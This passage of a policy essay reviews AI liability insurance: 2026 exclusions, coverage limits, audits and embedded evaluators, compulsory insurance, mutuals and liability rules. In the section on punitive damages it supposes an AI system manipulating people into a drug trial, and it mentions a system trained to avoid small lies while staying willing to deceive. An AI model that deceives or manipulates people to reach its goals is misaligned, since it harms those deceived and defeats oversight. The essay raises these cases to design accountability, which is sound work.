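| Coalition | Deepfakes and cyberattacks that use AI |
| Apollo ibott | Harm caused by autonomous systems |
| HSB | Injury, property damage and advertising claims at ordinary businesses |
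| QBE | Fines under the AI Act |

Insurers' public descriptions of their AI coverage may overstate what the contracts cover. Leung and colleagues compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products, older policy types and exclusions, and recorded which threats each one covered, excluded or left unclear. They counted a threat as covered if the insurer's marketing named it, so they call their count an upper bound. Customers find out what a contract really covers only when they make a claim, and most of these products are too new to have much of a claims record.

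Coverage limits are also low. According to CSIS, one customer can buy at most $25 million to $50 million of coverage, so a company that could do $100 million of harm would have to leave at least half of it uninsured. That much coverage is enough for a business whose chatbot gives bad advice, but it is a tiny fraction of what a leading developer could owe.

Developers have the most trouble buying cover. *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, a news report, quotes Kevin Kalinich, head of cyber risk at the broker Aon, saying of model providers that "we don't yet have enough capacity." Kalinich has said that insurers might absorb one very large loss at one company, but can't afford a mistake by an AI provider that causes losses at many of their customers at once.

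Small firms face a different obstacle. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports that they have no "admitted" AI policy to buy to replace the cover they are losing. An admitted insurer holds a license in the customer's state and generally submits its policy wording to the state regulator. A large company with a specialist broker can look elsewhere, but a roofing contractor may not know that alternatives exist. This finding comes from Trades Coverage, a marketplace that sells insurance to contractors and so presumably has a commercial interest in the subject.

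How well these products encourage safety depends on what the insurers check. Munich Re tests the models it guarantees, and the insurer Beazley now asks customers set questions about how they govern their AI before covering them. AIUC sells cover alongside a certificate under its own standard, AIUC-1. These are early forms of insurance that could reward safeguards. But Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* warns that without independent evaluation of models, insurers are pricing uncertainty instead of risk. QBE avoids some of this difficulty by relying on the AI Act, so its private cover depends on a public rule.

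### The exclusions of 2026

While specialists add AI cover, larger insurers are preparing to remove it. Many American insurers build their policies from standard wording written by the Insurance Services Office, owned by the data company Verisk. In January 2026, the office introduced optional wording that excludes generative AI from commercial general liability insurance, the basic policy that pays when a business injures someone or damages their property (Lyons 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*).

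*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three versions of the AI exclusion. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and claims such as libel. The second removes cover only for libel, advertising and similar claims. The third removes cover for finished products and completed work, which a builder relies on after a job ends.

The broadest version excludes harm "arising out of" generative AI, which can apply even when AI played only a small part. Rosanes gives the example of a contractor who uses AI for one estimate and does the rest of the job in the usual way. If that estimate contributes to a later accident, the insurer could refuse the whole claim. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* reports that W.R. Berkley went further and proposed to exclude any claim that results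 from any use of AI.

The exclusion's wording will also cause disputes. According to Lyons, it defines generative AI as a trained system that can create "content or responses." Lyons illustrates insurers' worries with a faulty AI camera on a production line. One bad setting could let through thousands of defective parts before anyone noticed, and produce thousands of identical claims. But a camera system that only accepts or rejects parts may not be generative AI. A court might decide that a rejection is a "response," or that the exclusion doesn't apply to the kind of accident insurers fear.

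By April 2026, Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG, a group that includes several of the largest American insurers, had all filed to use the standard AI exclusions or their own versions, as Rosanes (2026) reports in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*. CSIS, citing the news site The Information, says state regulators approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI. Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*.

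The approval rate is weaker evidence of a withdrawal than it looks. State regulators mainly check that insurers can pay claims and treat customers fairly, and CSIS notes that they don't generally decide which risks insurers should take. An approval allows an insurer to use the exclusion, but the insurer may choose not to.

The most detailed count, by Trades Coverage, found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions by the end of July 2026, up from none in mid-2025, and 2,369 of them were already in force. CSIS counts a little over 60 insurers that filed for exclusions in 2026, so a typical insurer probably accounts for dozens of records. The count shows that the exclusions are available almost everywhere, but because it covers filings rather than policies, it doesn't measure how many businesses have lost cover.

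Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer whom Jergler interviewed, expects insurers to start using the exclusions soon, but thinks nobody will know how widely until policies come up for renewal. Counting exclusions could also miss part of the change. The law firm Fenwick warns that insurers may narrow cover through new definitions or application questions rather than through one obvious clause.

Some people in the insurance industry think the exclusions go too far. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, said in October 2026 that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty," as Saini (2026) reports in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*. Brokers need coverage to sell, but insurers do too, and a big broker's customers have some power to demand better terms.

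CSIS is more alarmed, mainly because the think tank wants faster adoption and companies that can't insure AI may not use it. It is less clear that this is bad for safety, since some uses of AI probably should wait until someone is willing to insure them. But a blanket exclusion discourages careful and careless uses alike.

### Developers and their contracts

OpenAI's insurance for AI risks reportedly stops at about $300 million. The news report that quotes Kalinich adds that one person familiar with the policy put the figure much lower, but that everyone agreed it was far too small for the multibillion-dollar claims the company faced. Semafor reported that Anthropic would use some of its own funds to pay its $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) confirms that insurance did not pay for all of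 it. A copyright settlement isn't a safety accident, but it shows how easily one claim can exceed a developer's cover.

In October 2026 Anthropic filed the document that American law requires before a company sells shares to the public. In it, Anthropic warned that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for a catastrophic AI-related incident, as quoted in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026). It also warned that one insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm, according to *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026).

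Lawyers write these warnings partly to protect a company from shareholders who might later complain that they weren't warned, so the warnings tend to list everything that could go wrong. Still, this one agrees with Aon's account of the market, and Anthropic has no obvious reason to make its insurance sound worse than it is.

Anthropic's finances have also changed since Trout wondered whether the company could survive a $20 billion liability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that it has $131 billion on hand. It could pay $20 billion without insurance, so the threat of liability gives it a reason to prevent accidents of that size. But Mowshowitz also puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, so much of the cash is already allocated.

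CSIS reports that AI vendors cap their liability by contract, which leaves the remaining loss with deployers and then consumers. Suppose a deployer pays a developer $200,000 a year under a contract that limits the developer's liability to one year's fees. If a flaw in the model costs the deployer $5 million, the deployer recovers $200,000 and bears the other $4.8 million. Its insurer won't cover that loss if its general policy now excludes AI.

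If the same flaw hits 1,000 such customers, the total loss is $5 billion and the developer owes at most $200 million. Apart from the risk that customers will leave, the developer therefore has too little reason to look for the flaw, even though only the developer, not the deployers, can fix the model, and it can do so for everyone at once.

Not every contract works this way. Sellers notes that Anthropic's filing discloses uncapped indemnities, which some vendors offer to maintain sales. A contract between a developer and a deployer also cannot take away a third party's right to sue either of them. But third parties have no say in the contract, and a deployer with few assets can leave them with nobody to collect from.

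### Customers and investors as inspectors

Insurers are only one of the private groups that might check on AI companies. Tomei and colleagues propose that customers also check before they buy AI systems, and investors before they invest. They see auditing as a way to make both easier. A hospital can refuse to buy a diagnostic system unless the seller provides independent test results. An investor can ask about past incidents and open lawsuits before agreeing on a price.

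The formula that Tomei and colleagues use to value an AI project, E(X) − λσ(X), shows how investors could reward care. Suppose two start-ups each have an expected return of $100 million, and investors set λ at 0.5. If the standard deviation of the return is $40 million for the careful start-up and $80 million for the careless one, they are worth $80 million and $60 million. Investors who can't tell them apart will value each at about $70 million. Proving its lower risk would raise the careful start-up's value by $10 million, so it will pay for an audit that costs less than that.

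The best argument that disclosure can spread without a law is that each company that publishes its audits makes silence look worse for the rest. A careless start-up would prefer not to publish, but once investors know that careful companies do, they can guess that a company that stays silent is careless.

The argument depends on disclosures that outsiders can compare and trust. If each company picks its own tests, even a careless company can find some that it will pass. Tomei and colleagues therefore want standardized disclosures, and they call on regulators, as well as economists and machine learning researchers, to help develop these market mechanisms.

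Anthropic's filing illustrates how much this approach relies on public rules. Investors know about the gaps in its insurance because securities law requires companies to describe their risks before selling shares to the public. Companies that stay private don't have to publish such a filing. An audit written for investors may also leave out harm to outsiders.

Government can also help by collecting data. CSIS recommends a federal database of AI incidents, modeled on one in aviation, that would help insurers estimate how often AI systems fail and how much those failures cost. Supporters of a free market could easily accept this, since it wouldn't restrict how anyone builds or uses AI.

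### Audits by invitation

Customers, investors and insurers can't rely on an audit of a leading AI developer unless the auditor has access to the company's internal information. Much of the important information is confidential, such as how a model behaves in internal tests and how secure its weights (the numbers that make up the model) are. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes that outside auditors get secure access to this information, verify what developers claim about safety and security, and compare developers' practices with relevant standards.

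They also propose four levels of assurance, so that readers can tell a quick check from a thorough one. At the lowest level, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time. At the highest, they check the company continuously and use methods that should work even if the company is trying to deceive them. If such levels caught on, a customer could require a particular level in a contract, as it might require a certain amount of insurance.

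Two developers have since given outsiders access on fairly generous terms. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

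OpenAI followed in November 2026 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works on subjects agreed with OpenAI. The groups publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These arrangements give evaluators much more than a few days with a finished model, and no statute had to set their terms. The right to publish matters most. Customers, insurers and a rival's investors get no help from an evaluator that can only advise the company in private, and the company can block a public warning if the evaluator needs its permission to publish.

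Anthropic compares the METR staff to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. The comparison is only partly right, because METR is there at Anthropic's invitation, whereas a bank can't send its examiners away. OpenAI has a say over the scope of each assessment, so an evaluator could do excellent work and still miss the most dangerous part of the business.

Evaluators working inside developers also don't solve insurers' main complaint. CSIS explains that insurers can't see which models their customers use, what they use them for, or whether the safeguards they describe exist. Most of those customers are deployers. An insurer could learn something about the model from a good report on Claude or GPT, but not whether a hospital has connected it to its prescription system without supervision.

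Voluntary audits are probably least common where they would be most useful, since a developer with something to hide can decline them. Even Anthropic doubts that voluntary action is enough. In Mowshowitz's reading of its filing, Anthropic accepts embedded evaluators unilaterally but insists that other steps to control the pace of AI development must apply to the whole industry. A month later, Sellers (2026) reported in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* that the company had delayed training its next model and was asking for mandatory checks on AI. A large developer may gain from rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, but a company that loses customers whenever it slows down alone would also have reason to ask for them.

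### First step or lasting withdrawal

Insurers excluded cyber losses from ordinary policies before cyber insurance became a large business, so the AI exclusions could be a normal early stage. An insurer has good reason to remove a risk from policies whose premiums never accounted for it and then sell separate cover. Customers are more likely to buy it once they know their old policy won't pay. On this view, Abraham and Sharkey should have hoped for the exclusions of 2026.

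Cyber insurers had similar difficulties at first. EconoFact points out that they lacked reliable records of past losses, that the risks kept changing, and that checking a customer's security could require intrusive access to its systems. According to Semafor, they suffered massive losses in the 2010s before they raised prices, narrowed their cover and built better risk models. CSIS says the cyber market needed about 20 years to mature, and AI will look very different in a fraction of that time.

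AI insurance also differs from cyber insurance in ways that make it less likely to grow without new law. When standard policies first dealt with cyber risk, businesses could already buy separate cyber insurance, according to Trades Coverage. But AI exclusions have appeared in standard policies before most small businesses have replacement coverage. Cyber insurance also pays for many of the customer's own costs, such as restoring its systems after an attack, so companies wanted it even when nobody could sue them. Demand for insurance against harm to strangers depends much more on the law.

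The third difference is that many companies rely on the same few AI models. If a widely used model has a dangerous flaw, thousands of insured businesses could make claims in the same week. An insurer normally relies on only a few of its customers having a bad year at once. Leung and colleagues consider this the clearest new obstacle to insuring AI. Cyberattacks can spread widely too, so the difference is one of degree, but the risk of simultaneous claims gives insurers a reason to keep coverage limits low even after they have learned to price ordinary AI mistakes.

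The exclusions are therefore probably a first step towards dedicated cover for common accidents at deployers, such as bad advice from a chatbot, because these losses are small enough to insure and frequent enough for insurers to learn from. For the largest losses at developers, and for failures that hit thousands of companies together, insurers seem more likely to withdraw for good. This fits Abraham and Sharkey's advice to consider each kind of liability separately, but not their general optimism.

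Policy renewals over the next year or two should show whether this is right. The two figures to watch are the share of renewed policies that contain an AI exclusion and the share of customers with an exclusion who buy AI cover elsewhere. Suppose 1,000 businesses renew and 600 receive an exclusion. If 300 of those 600 buy separate cover within two years, the market is developing as cyber insurance did, but if only 20 do, it probably isn't.

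A low number could mean that insurers are unwilling to provide enough cover or that businesses don't want to buy it. If insurers refuse to quote a price or offer only small amounts, better data or public support for the largest losses might help. If businesses turn down cover at a fair price, they probably don't expect to pay for the harm they cause. More data wouldn't change that, but stricter liability or a duty to insure could. Insurers and brokers hold the records needed to tell the two cases apart, including applications they rejected and quotes that customers refused.

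Most of the published figures can't settle the question, and many come from companies with something to sell. Trades Coverage counts contractors who have lost cover, and it sells insurance to contractors. CSIS reports that the cumulative number of American lawsuits over generative AI rose by 978 percent between 2021 and 2025, but the data come from Testudo, which sells AI insurance, and a running total that starts near zero will grow quickly in percentage terms. AIUC's estimate that an AI catastrophe could cause about $100 billion of direct damage helps advertise its product. These figures may be right, but data collected by state regulators would be easier to trust.

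The most useful renewal data for safety would be the premiums that similar customers pay. If two companies of the same size use the same model for the same work, and only one has a good safeguard, that company should pay noticeably less. If both pay the same, dedicated AI insurance would give companies no reason to buy the safeguard, even though the market could grow as large as cyber insurance.

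## The case for liability rules and compulsory insurance

Governments can create the missing demand for AI insurance by making developers pay for the harm they cause and requiring them to insure against it. An insurer then loses money when its customer causes an accident, so it has a reason to inspect the customer and insist on safeguards. Weil and Trout both advocate this approach, but they disagree about how much a developer should owe and what to do about disasters too large for anyone to pay for.

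*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) argues that verifiers would be tempted to be lenient if developers chose and paid them, and presents compulsory insurance as an alternative. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers can pay claims. Insurers would assess each developer's safety, using their own specialists or outside evaluators, and write safety conditions into the policy.

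Insurers could base premiums on what they can observe before any accident, such as the computing power used to train a model, its safety test results and how widely customers use it. Policies would last a year, but insurers would reassess the risk after a major change, such as a new training run or a decision to publish a model's weights. Insurers would charge more for systems they found hard to evaluate, so developers could save money by making their systems easier to inspect.

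None of this works unless developers are liable. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Liability and Insurance Comments*, warned a California policy group that requiring insurance can't make up for a lack of liability. They also warned against safe harbors, which protect a company from lawsuits if it takes certain steps, because the company then has much less reason to take any others.

Weil and Arnold compare liability to a price on carbon emissions. They reject a tax on AI risk as impractical because nobody can measure the risk in advance. But an insurer also has to estimate the risk in advance, and a compulsory premium that rises with risk is much like a tax set by a private company. Weil replies that insurers need only a price at which they are willing to sell cover, and that they covered satellites and nuclear reactors before they had any record of losses. Insurers also have an advantage over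 a tax office because they lose their own money if they set the price too low, but this applies only to losses they can afford to pay.

### How insurance can reduce harm or increase it

Trout's net regulatory effect is the harm that insurers prevent minus the harm that insurance encourages. To work it out, Trout starts with the care a company would take if nothing distorted its incentives. The company would add precautions until the next one cost more than the harm it prevented.

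Real companies usually take less care than this, because of limited assets, competition, overconfidence and the other failures already discussed. Buying insurance reduces their care further, since they then have less to lose. The insurer's inspections, conditions and pricing have the opposite effect, and if that effect is larger, the company takes more care than it would without insurance.

Suppose a company should spend $10 million a year on safety but spends only $4 million. Once insured, it is tempted to cut spending to $2 million. If the insurer's demands raise spending to $7 million, insurance has made the company safer, even though it still spends too little. If they raise it only to $3 million, the public would have been better off without the insurance.

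### A $30 billion policy

Compulsory insurance could help or backfire in the case of the developer with $10 billion in assets and a 1 percent annual chance of causing a $100 billion loss. Without insurance, the developer declines a $100 million precaution that would halve that chance, because halving the risk to its $10 billion in assets is worth only $50 million to it.

Now suppose the law makes the developer liable for up to $30 billion and requires it to insure the whole amount. A fair premium, which just covers the expected claims, would be 1 percent of $30 billion, or $300 million a year. With the precaution, the premium would be $150 million. If the insurer can verify that the precaution is in place, the developer saves $150 million by spending $100 million, so it takes the precaution.

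If the insurer can't verify it, the premium is $300 million either way, and even the original $50 million incentive disappears, because the insurer will pay any claim in full.

Without the limit on liability, the developer would still owe the rest of the $100 billion after the policy paid out, so its own $10 billion would remain at stake. The precaution would then be worth $50 million more to the developer, whether or not the insurer could verify it.

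| Developer's position | Value of the $100 million precaution to the developer | Does it buy the precaution? |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $50 million | No |
| Liability capped at $30 billion and fully insured, precaution verified | $150 million | Yes |
| Liability capped at $30 billion and fully insured, precaution not verified | Nothing | No |
| $30 billion of insurance without a liability cap, precaution verified | $200 million | Yes |
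| $30 billion of insurance without a liability cap, precaution not verified | $50 million | No |

Car insurance provides some evidence that verification changes behavior. Trout cites a study of American drivers who let their insurer monitor them in exchange for a possible discount. They were already safer than average, and they became 30 percent safer once monitored. But no device exists that can track an AI laboratory's safety the way a car can record how hard its driver brakes.

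In this example, halving the risk lowers the developer's premium by half a percent of the sum insured, so the premium saving alone exceeds the cost of the precaution only if the policy is larger than $20 billion. Trout thinks that is about the most commercial insurers could provide to one company. Even with a $30 billion policy under the cap, the developer would turn down a precaution that cost $300 million, although it would prevent $500 million of expected harm.

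An insurer can also refuse to issue a policy until the developer takes the precaution. Cyber insurers have done this with multi-factor authentication, which makes users prove their identity in more than one way. If a developer can't legally operate without insurance, a refusal is a much stronger threat than a higher premium. But the insurer must still be able to check that the developer took the precaution.

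### When insurers make companies safer

Trout compared many kinds of insurance to find out when insurers put serious effort into prevention. The conditions that favor it are roughly these:

1. The customers are a few large companies, so that each inspection is worth its cost. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get a disproportionate amount of attention.
2. The possible loss is large enough to threaten the insurer. It then can't afford to sell cheap policies and wait to learn from the claims.
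3. Claims follow soon after the mistakes that cause them. Asbestos claims came decades later, when raising a company's premium could no longer change what it had done.
4. The law is stable and clear about who must pay. Otherwise the insurer may find it cheaper to fight claims than to prevent accidents.
5. The insurer specializes in the industry. American Nuclear Insurers, for example, employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and adjusts premiums according to what the inspectors find.
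6. The insurer keeps the benefit of its safety work. In a competitive market, a rival can wait until an insurer has made its customer safer and then offer that customer a lower price.

Studies of pollution insurance fit this pattern. For frequent, minor pollution, insurance sometimes made companies more careless or helped only slightly, but it seems to have reduced harm from oil spills and leaking storage tanks.

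AI developers meet the first two conditions well, since they are few and could cause enormous losses. But the technology changes so quickly that an insurer can't be sure which safeguards will still work next year. Insurers also struggle when criminals cause the harm, because criminals adapt to new defenses. To cover an attack on a power grid by somebody using an AI model, an insurer has to predict how both the model and the attacker will behave.

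### Two kinds of insurance mandate

A duty to insure can satisfy most of these conditions or almost none, depending on how lawmakers write it. Trout contrasts a design that would achieve little with one that might work.

| | Broad, shallow and permissive | Narrow, deep and restrictive |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and deployers | A few leading developers |
| Harms covered | A wide variety, including small, frequent accidents | Specific catastrophes |
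| Minimum cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers may exclude catastrophes | Insurers may not exclude the catastrophes named in the law |
| Who may insure | Almost any insurer, including one the developer owns | Only financially strong insurers that the developer does not own outright |

Trout expects several insurers to compete for the new customers under the broad mandate. Most would do little research in advance and would learn which customers were risky from their claims. They would spread their effort over many small policies. They would exclude catastrophes if the law let them, so the mandate would mostly cover accidents that markets already do something to prevent.

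The narrow mandate would force someone to study the dangers that insurers normally avoid, such as attacks with biological weapons or the failure of critical infrastructure. But it would be difficult to find an insurer willing to cover them. Insurers told Trout that a few might offer up to a few hundred million dollars of such cover, for a yearly premium of about 6 to 10 percent of the sum insured, compared with the usual 0.05 to 0.5 percent for cyber insurance. Trout expects that nobody would offer cover much above $500 million.

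Even if a developer found $2 billion of cover, the saving on its premium might not justify the $100 million precaution. Halving the risk would cut a fair premium by only $10 million. If insurers charged 10 percent of the sum insured and halved the price for a developer that halved its risk, the developer would save $100 million and just break even. Trout's minimum would therefore have to work mainly by creating an insurer with the expertise to set safety conditions and the power to refuse cover.

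Investors could supply some of the missing money. Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, propose catastrophe bonds, which governments could make compulsory. Investors put money into a fund and the developer pays them for taking the risk. If a specified AI disaster happens, the fund pays for the damage and the investors lose some or all of their money. (Reti runs a start-up that measures AI risk.)

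Reti and Weil assume that investors would expect to lose 2 percent of their money a year and would want a return of 10 to 14 percent. If five leading developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds would provide a total of $350 million to $500 million of cover. This is a small start compared with $2 billion for each developer. But because investors would want several times their expected loss, developers would have a stronger reason to be careful. By the same formula, a developer that halved investors' expected loss to 1 percent would pay only 5 to 7 percent.

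### Why Trout wants a mutual and would bar captives

Trout would prefer cover to come from a mutual, an insurer owned jointly by its policyholders. The industry would form the mutual under the threat that the government would otherwise make insurance companies pool their money and provide the cover at a higher price. Trout considers this second arrangement, called a joint underwriting association, a good fallback.

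A mutual returns any surplus to its members, so they gain when it prevents accidents. It can borrow engineers from the AI companies, which employ most of the people who understand the technology. It can also pay for safety research that no single developer would fund, because its members share the cost and the benefit. The members elect its board, so each developer gets some say over how much risk its rivals take. According to Trout, nearly all the best-known cases in which insurers made an industry safer involve mutuals.

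This evidence comes from industries in which members could agree on what safe practice looked like. If AI developers are overconfident in the same way, the board they elect may be too. A mutual with five members would also spread its risk poorly. If it had no other source of money, each member would owe about $6 billion after a $30 billion claim. That would give members a strong reason to watch each other, but a developer without $6 billion might fail because of another developer's accident.

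Trout would require any insurer under the mandate to have a high rating for financial strength, to guard against cheap or reckless cover. Such a rating is an estimate of how likely the insurer is to be able to pay claims, so the rating agency would need its own view of how dangerous AI is.

A captive is an insurance company owned by the firm it insures. Large companies often use captives to satisfy insurance requirements, and Alphabet and Microsoft have their own. If one of these companies took a precaution and its captive cut the premium by $150 million, the captive would lose the same amount that the parent saved. The group would gain only from having fewer accidents, just as it would without insurance.

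Trout argues that even a company that can pay $30 billion itself, and so already has the full $150 million incentive, may underestimate the danger or hurry to keep up with rivals, and that a captive's managers, who work for the same group, are unlikely to stop it. An outside insurer has no stake in which developer wins the race. If the richest developers all used captives, too few customers might also be left for anyone to offer smaller developers cover.

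Trout's employer, AIUC, could gain from laws that increase demand for AI insurance, though the mutual that Trout prefers might also compete with it.

### Which liability rule insurers can work with

The liability rule determines what an insurer has to predict. Under negligence, the insurer has to predict how likely an accident is, how much it would cost, and whether a court would find that the developer was careless and that the carelessness caused the harm.

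Suppose the insurer of the $30 billion policy thinks the developer would lose in court half the time. The fair premium falls from $300 million to $150 million, and halving the chance of an accident would cut it by only $75 million, less than the precaution costs. Hiring better lawyers to halve the chance of losing in court would cut the premium by the same amount without making anybody safer.

Negligence works much better if courts are sure to treat the precaution as reasonable care, because a developer that took it would then pay almost no premium. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil doubts that courts will require enough care from developers. After a road accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether she should have been driving such a large car. Similarly, Weil expects a developer that ran all the usual safety tests to escape liability, even if its engineers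 knew that the safeguards would probably fail.

Weil wants courts to apply strict liability to advanced AI, as they do to blasting with dynamite and keeping tigers, because such activities can be very dangerous even when people are careful. Insurers would no longer have to predict whether a court would consider a developer careful, but they would still have to predict accidents, their cost, and whether victims could trace the harm to the developer. Courts could adopt this rule without new legislation, but developers would surely dispute that their work belongs in the same category.

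Strict liability matters even more if one insurer covers the whole industry, as Trout's mutual probably would. In negligence cases, courts often compare a company with common practice in its industry. An insurer that covers every developer could limit claims by keeping common practice undemanding. It would want its most careless members to become as careful as the others, but it might oppose a new safety technique that made all of them look negligent. Under strict liability, it would pay for accidents whether or not its members had followed common practice.

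Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, would go further and make the developer the only party that victims can sue after a catastrophe. Otherwise, the companies that supplied, adapted and used the model might each buy insurance against the same disaster, and each insurer would have to predict how a court would divide the blame. With only one liable party, insurers can put all the money they are willing to risk behind one policy. American nuclear law works similarly. Deployers would have less reason to be careful, but Trout accepts this drawback because deployers have less control as AI systems become more autonomous.

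A proposal published by Lawfare would instead spread liability across the industry. If a catastrophe cost more than the responsible developer could pay, the other leading developers would have to cover the rest. Each developer's insurer would then have to predict the other developers' accidents too.

Trout also wants a cap on what a developer can owe, so that an insurer knows the most it could have to pay. Trout doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers any more careful, and thinks it would just discourage companies from building AI. Weil objects that a cap makes sense if the aim is to compensate victims, but not if it is to prevent catastrophes. The cap makes little difference when it is far above what the developer and its insurer can pay, because nobody could collect more than that. It matters more for the richest companies, which could pay a great deal beyond their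 insurance.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Neither liability nor insurance gives developers enough reason to prevent a catastrophe that would bankrupt everyone involved. Weil admits that, for such extreme losses, an insurer has no more at stake than an auditor the developer pays. An insurer that would go bankrupt after a $200 billion disaster has no financial reason to worry about a $2 trillion one. Weil would therefore make insurers disclose their risk assessments, with liability for false ones, and would keep some public oversight of the largest risks.

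Weil would also have courts punish developers for near misses. Suppose an AI system running a drug trial can't find enough volunteers, so it manipulates people into joining, and some of them suffer serious side effects. The developer would pay for those injuries. But the case also shows that the system deceives people to reach its goals, and a similar system with more power might cause a catastrophe. Because nobody could make the developer pay after such a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages now, on top of compensation, for the risk that something far worse could have happened.

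Penalties for near misses can address a larger catastrophe if more near misses come before it. Weil cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. If there are 1,000 near misses for every disaster of that size, a penalty of $16 billion per near miss would make the developer's expected payments match the expected harm. A rich developer or a very large insurance policy could cover that. If there are only 10 near misses, each penalty would have to be $1.6 trillion, which no company could pay.

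A developer with $10 billion could not pay the $16 billion penalty from its own funds, so its compulsory insurance would have to cover punitive damages. The insurer would then have to predict how a court would estimate the chance of a catastrophe that never happened.

Developers might also learn to avoid near misses without avoiding catastrophes. For example, they could train a system to stop telling small, easily discovered lies but leave it just as willing to deceive people when it had more to gain. Weil acknowledges this problem in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* and proposes larger penalties for accidents whose prevention would do more to make a catastrophe less likely. That seems right in principle, but courts would have to judge how much preventing a particular accident would reduce the risk of catastrophe, which AI researchers can't yet do.

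Weil's simpler reason for optimism is that many precautions would reduce both insurable and uninsurable losses. These include better protection against model theft, stronger containment during tests and closer monitoring of AI agents. Weil gives the example of a July 2026 breach involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, which exposed weaknesses in safeguards and containment that could also contribute to a much larger disaster.

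Not all precautions overlap in this way. An insurer has little reason to pay for research into controlling AI systems far more capable than today's. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes that the government charge developers for the risks from such systems instead.

### Who would pay for stricter liability

Mark Geistfeld argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could leave customers worse off even if it made AI safer. Many people already have health insurance that pays when they are injured. If a developer must also insure against the same injuries, customers pay twice, once through health premiums and again through the price of the product. Suppose strict liability prevents $50 million of injuries a year but adds $80 million to the cost of insurance. Customers would be better off under negligence, unless they could avoid paying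 for duplicate cover.

This is a good argument against strict liability for everyday accidents that harm customers. It is weaker for harm to outsiders, who don't choose to buy the product, and for catastrophes whose losses far exceed what ordinary policies would pay. The argument therefore mostly doesn't apply to Trout's narrow mandate, but it does apply to Weil's broader version of strict liability.

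A mandate could also hurt small developers. At 6 to 10 percent of the sum insured, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. By Trout's figures, that is more than Cohere's annualized revenue in 2025. Trout would apply the mandate only to the leading developers, but suggests that if lawmakers included smaller ones, they could scale the required cover to each company's activity.

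Weil says that if a developer can't afford the premium for a dangerous activity, the system is working. That is true if the premium reflects the danger. But an insurer that expects to lose 1 percent of the sum insured and charges 10 percent is charging mostly for its own uncertainty and profit. A careful small developer would pay this extra charge just as a careless one would, and could go out of business even though its work was worth doing.

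Insurers might also lobby for weaker liability, since that would reduce their claims. Trout replies that victims' lawyers lobby against insurers, that courts tend to award more when the defendant has insurance, and that a study of American liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s found that insurers had surprisingly little influence. But those reforms concerned liability in general. A mutual owned by the leading AI developers would combine an insurer's interest in fewer claims with its owners' political power, and Trout's evidence has little bearing on that combination. Insurers do sometimes lobby for stricter safety rules, as American car insurers did for airbags.

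The last worry is that private regulation would discourage the government from developing its own expertise. Trout takes this seriously but argues that private and public rules can strengthen each other. Insurers can try out a safety measure before the government requires it, and the threat of public regulation can keep private regulators strict. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think liability should mainly fill gaps until proper regulation is in place. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) disagrees, arguing that liability directly addresses the main problem, which is that developers impose risks on other people.

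Weil's 2026 plan appeals to governments partly because they would not need experts to judge which models are safe. But they would still have to decide how much insurance each developer must buy. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil says that this requires regulators to estimate the greatest harm an AI system is likely to cause, and that they will probably first need better ways of testing AI systems.

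## The case for licensed private verifiers

Supporters of licensed verifiers would have public officials decide how safe AI systems must be and license private specialists to check whether systems meet that standard. The specialists would choose the tests and could replace them without waiting for a new law.

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, who works at Anthropic, call their version of this idea a regulatory market. Such a market would regulate Anthropic. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) set out an earlier version when both had ties to OpenAI.

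### How a regulatory market works

The government first sets a required outcome, which can be a number, such as how often a bank's AI system may approve fraudulent payments, or a principle, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents for self-driving cars. To get a license, a private regulator must show that its methods achieve that outcome. Companies must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but they can choose which one.

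A private regulator does more than an auditor. It can write detailed requirements for its customers, monitor whether they comply and penalize them if they don't. Hadfield and Clark expect private regulators to invent new tools. One that oversees banks, for example, might build software that regularly samples a bank's transactions and checks how the bank's AI systems handled them. Private regulators would also take over some of the safety testing that AI developers now do themselves.

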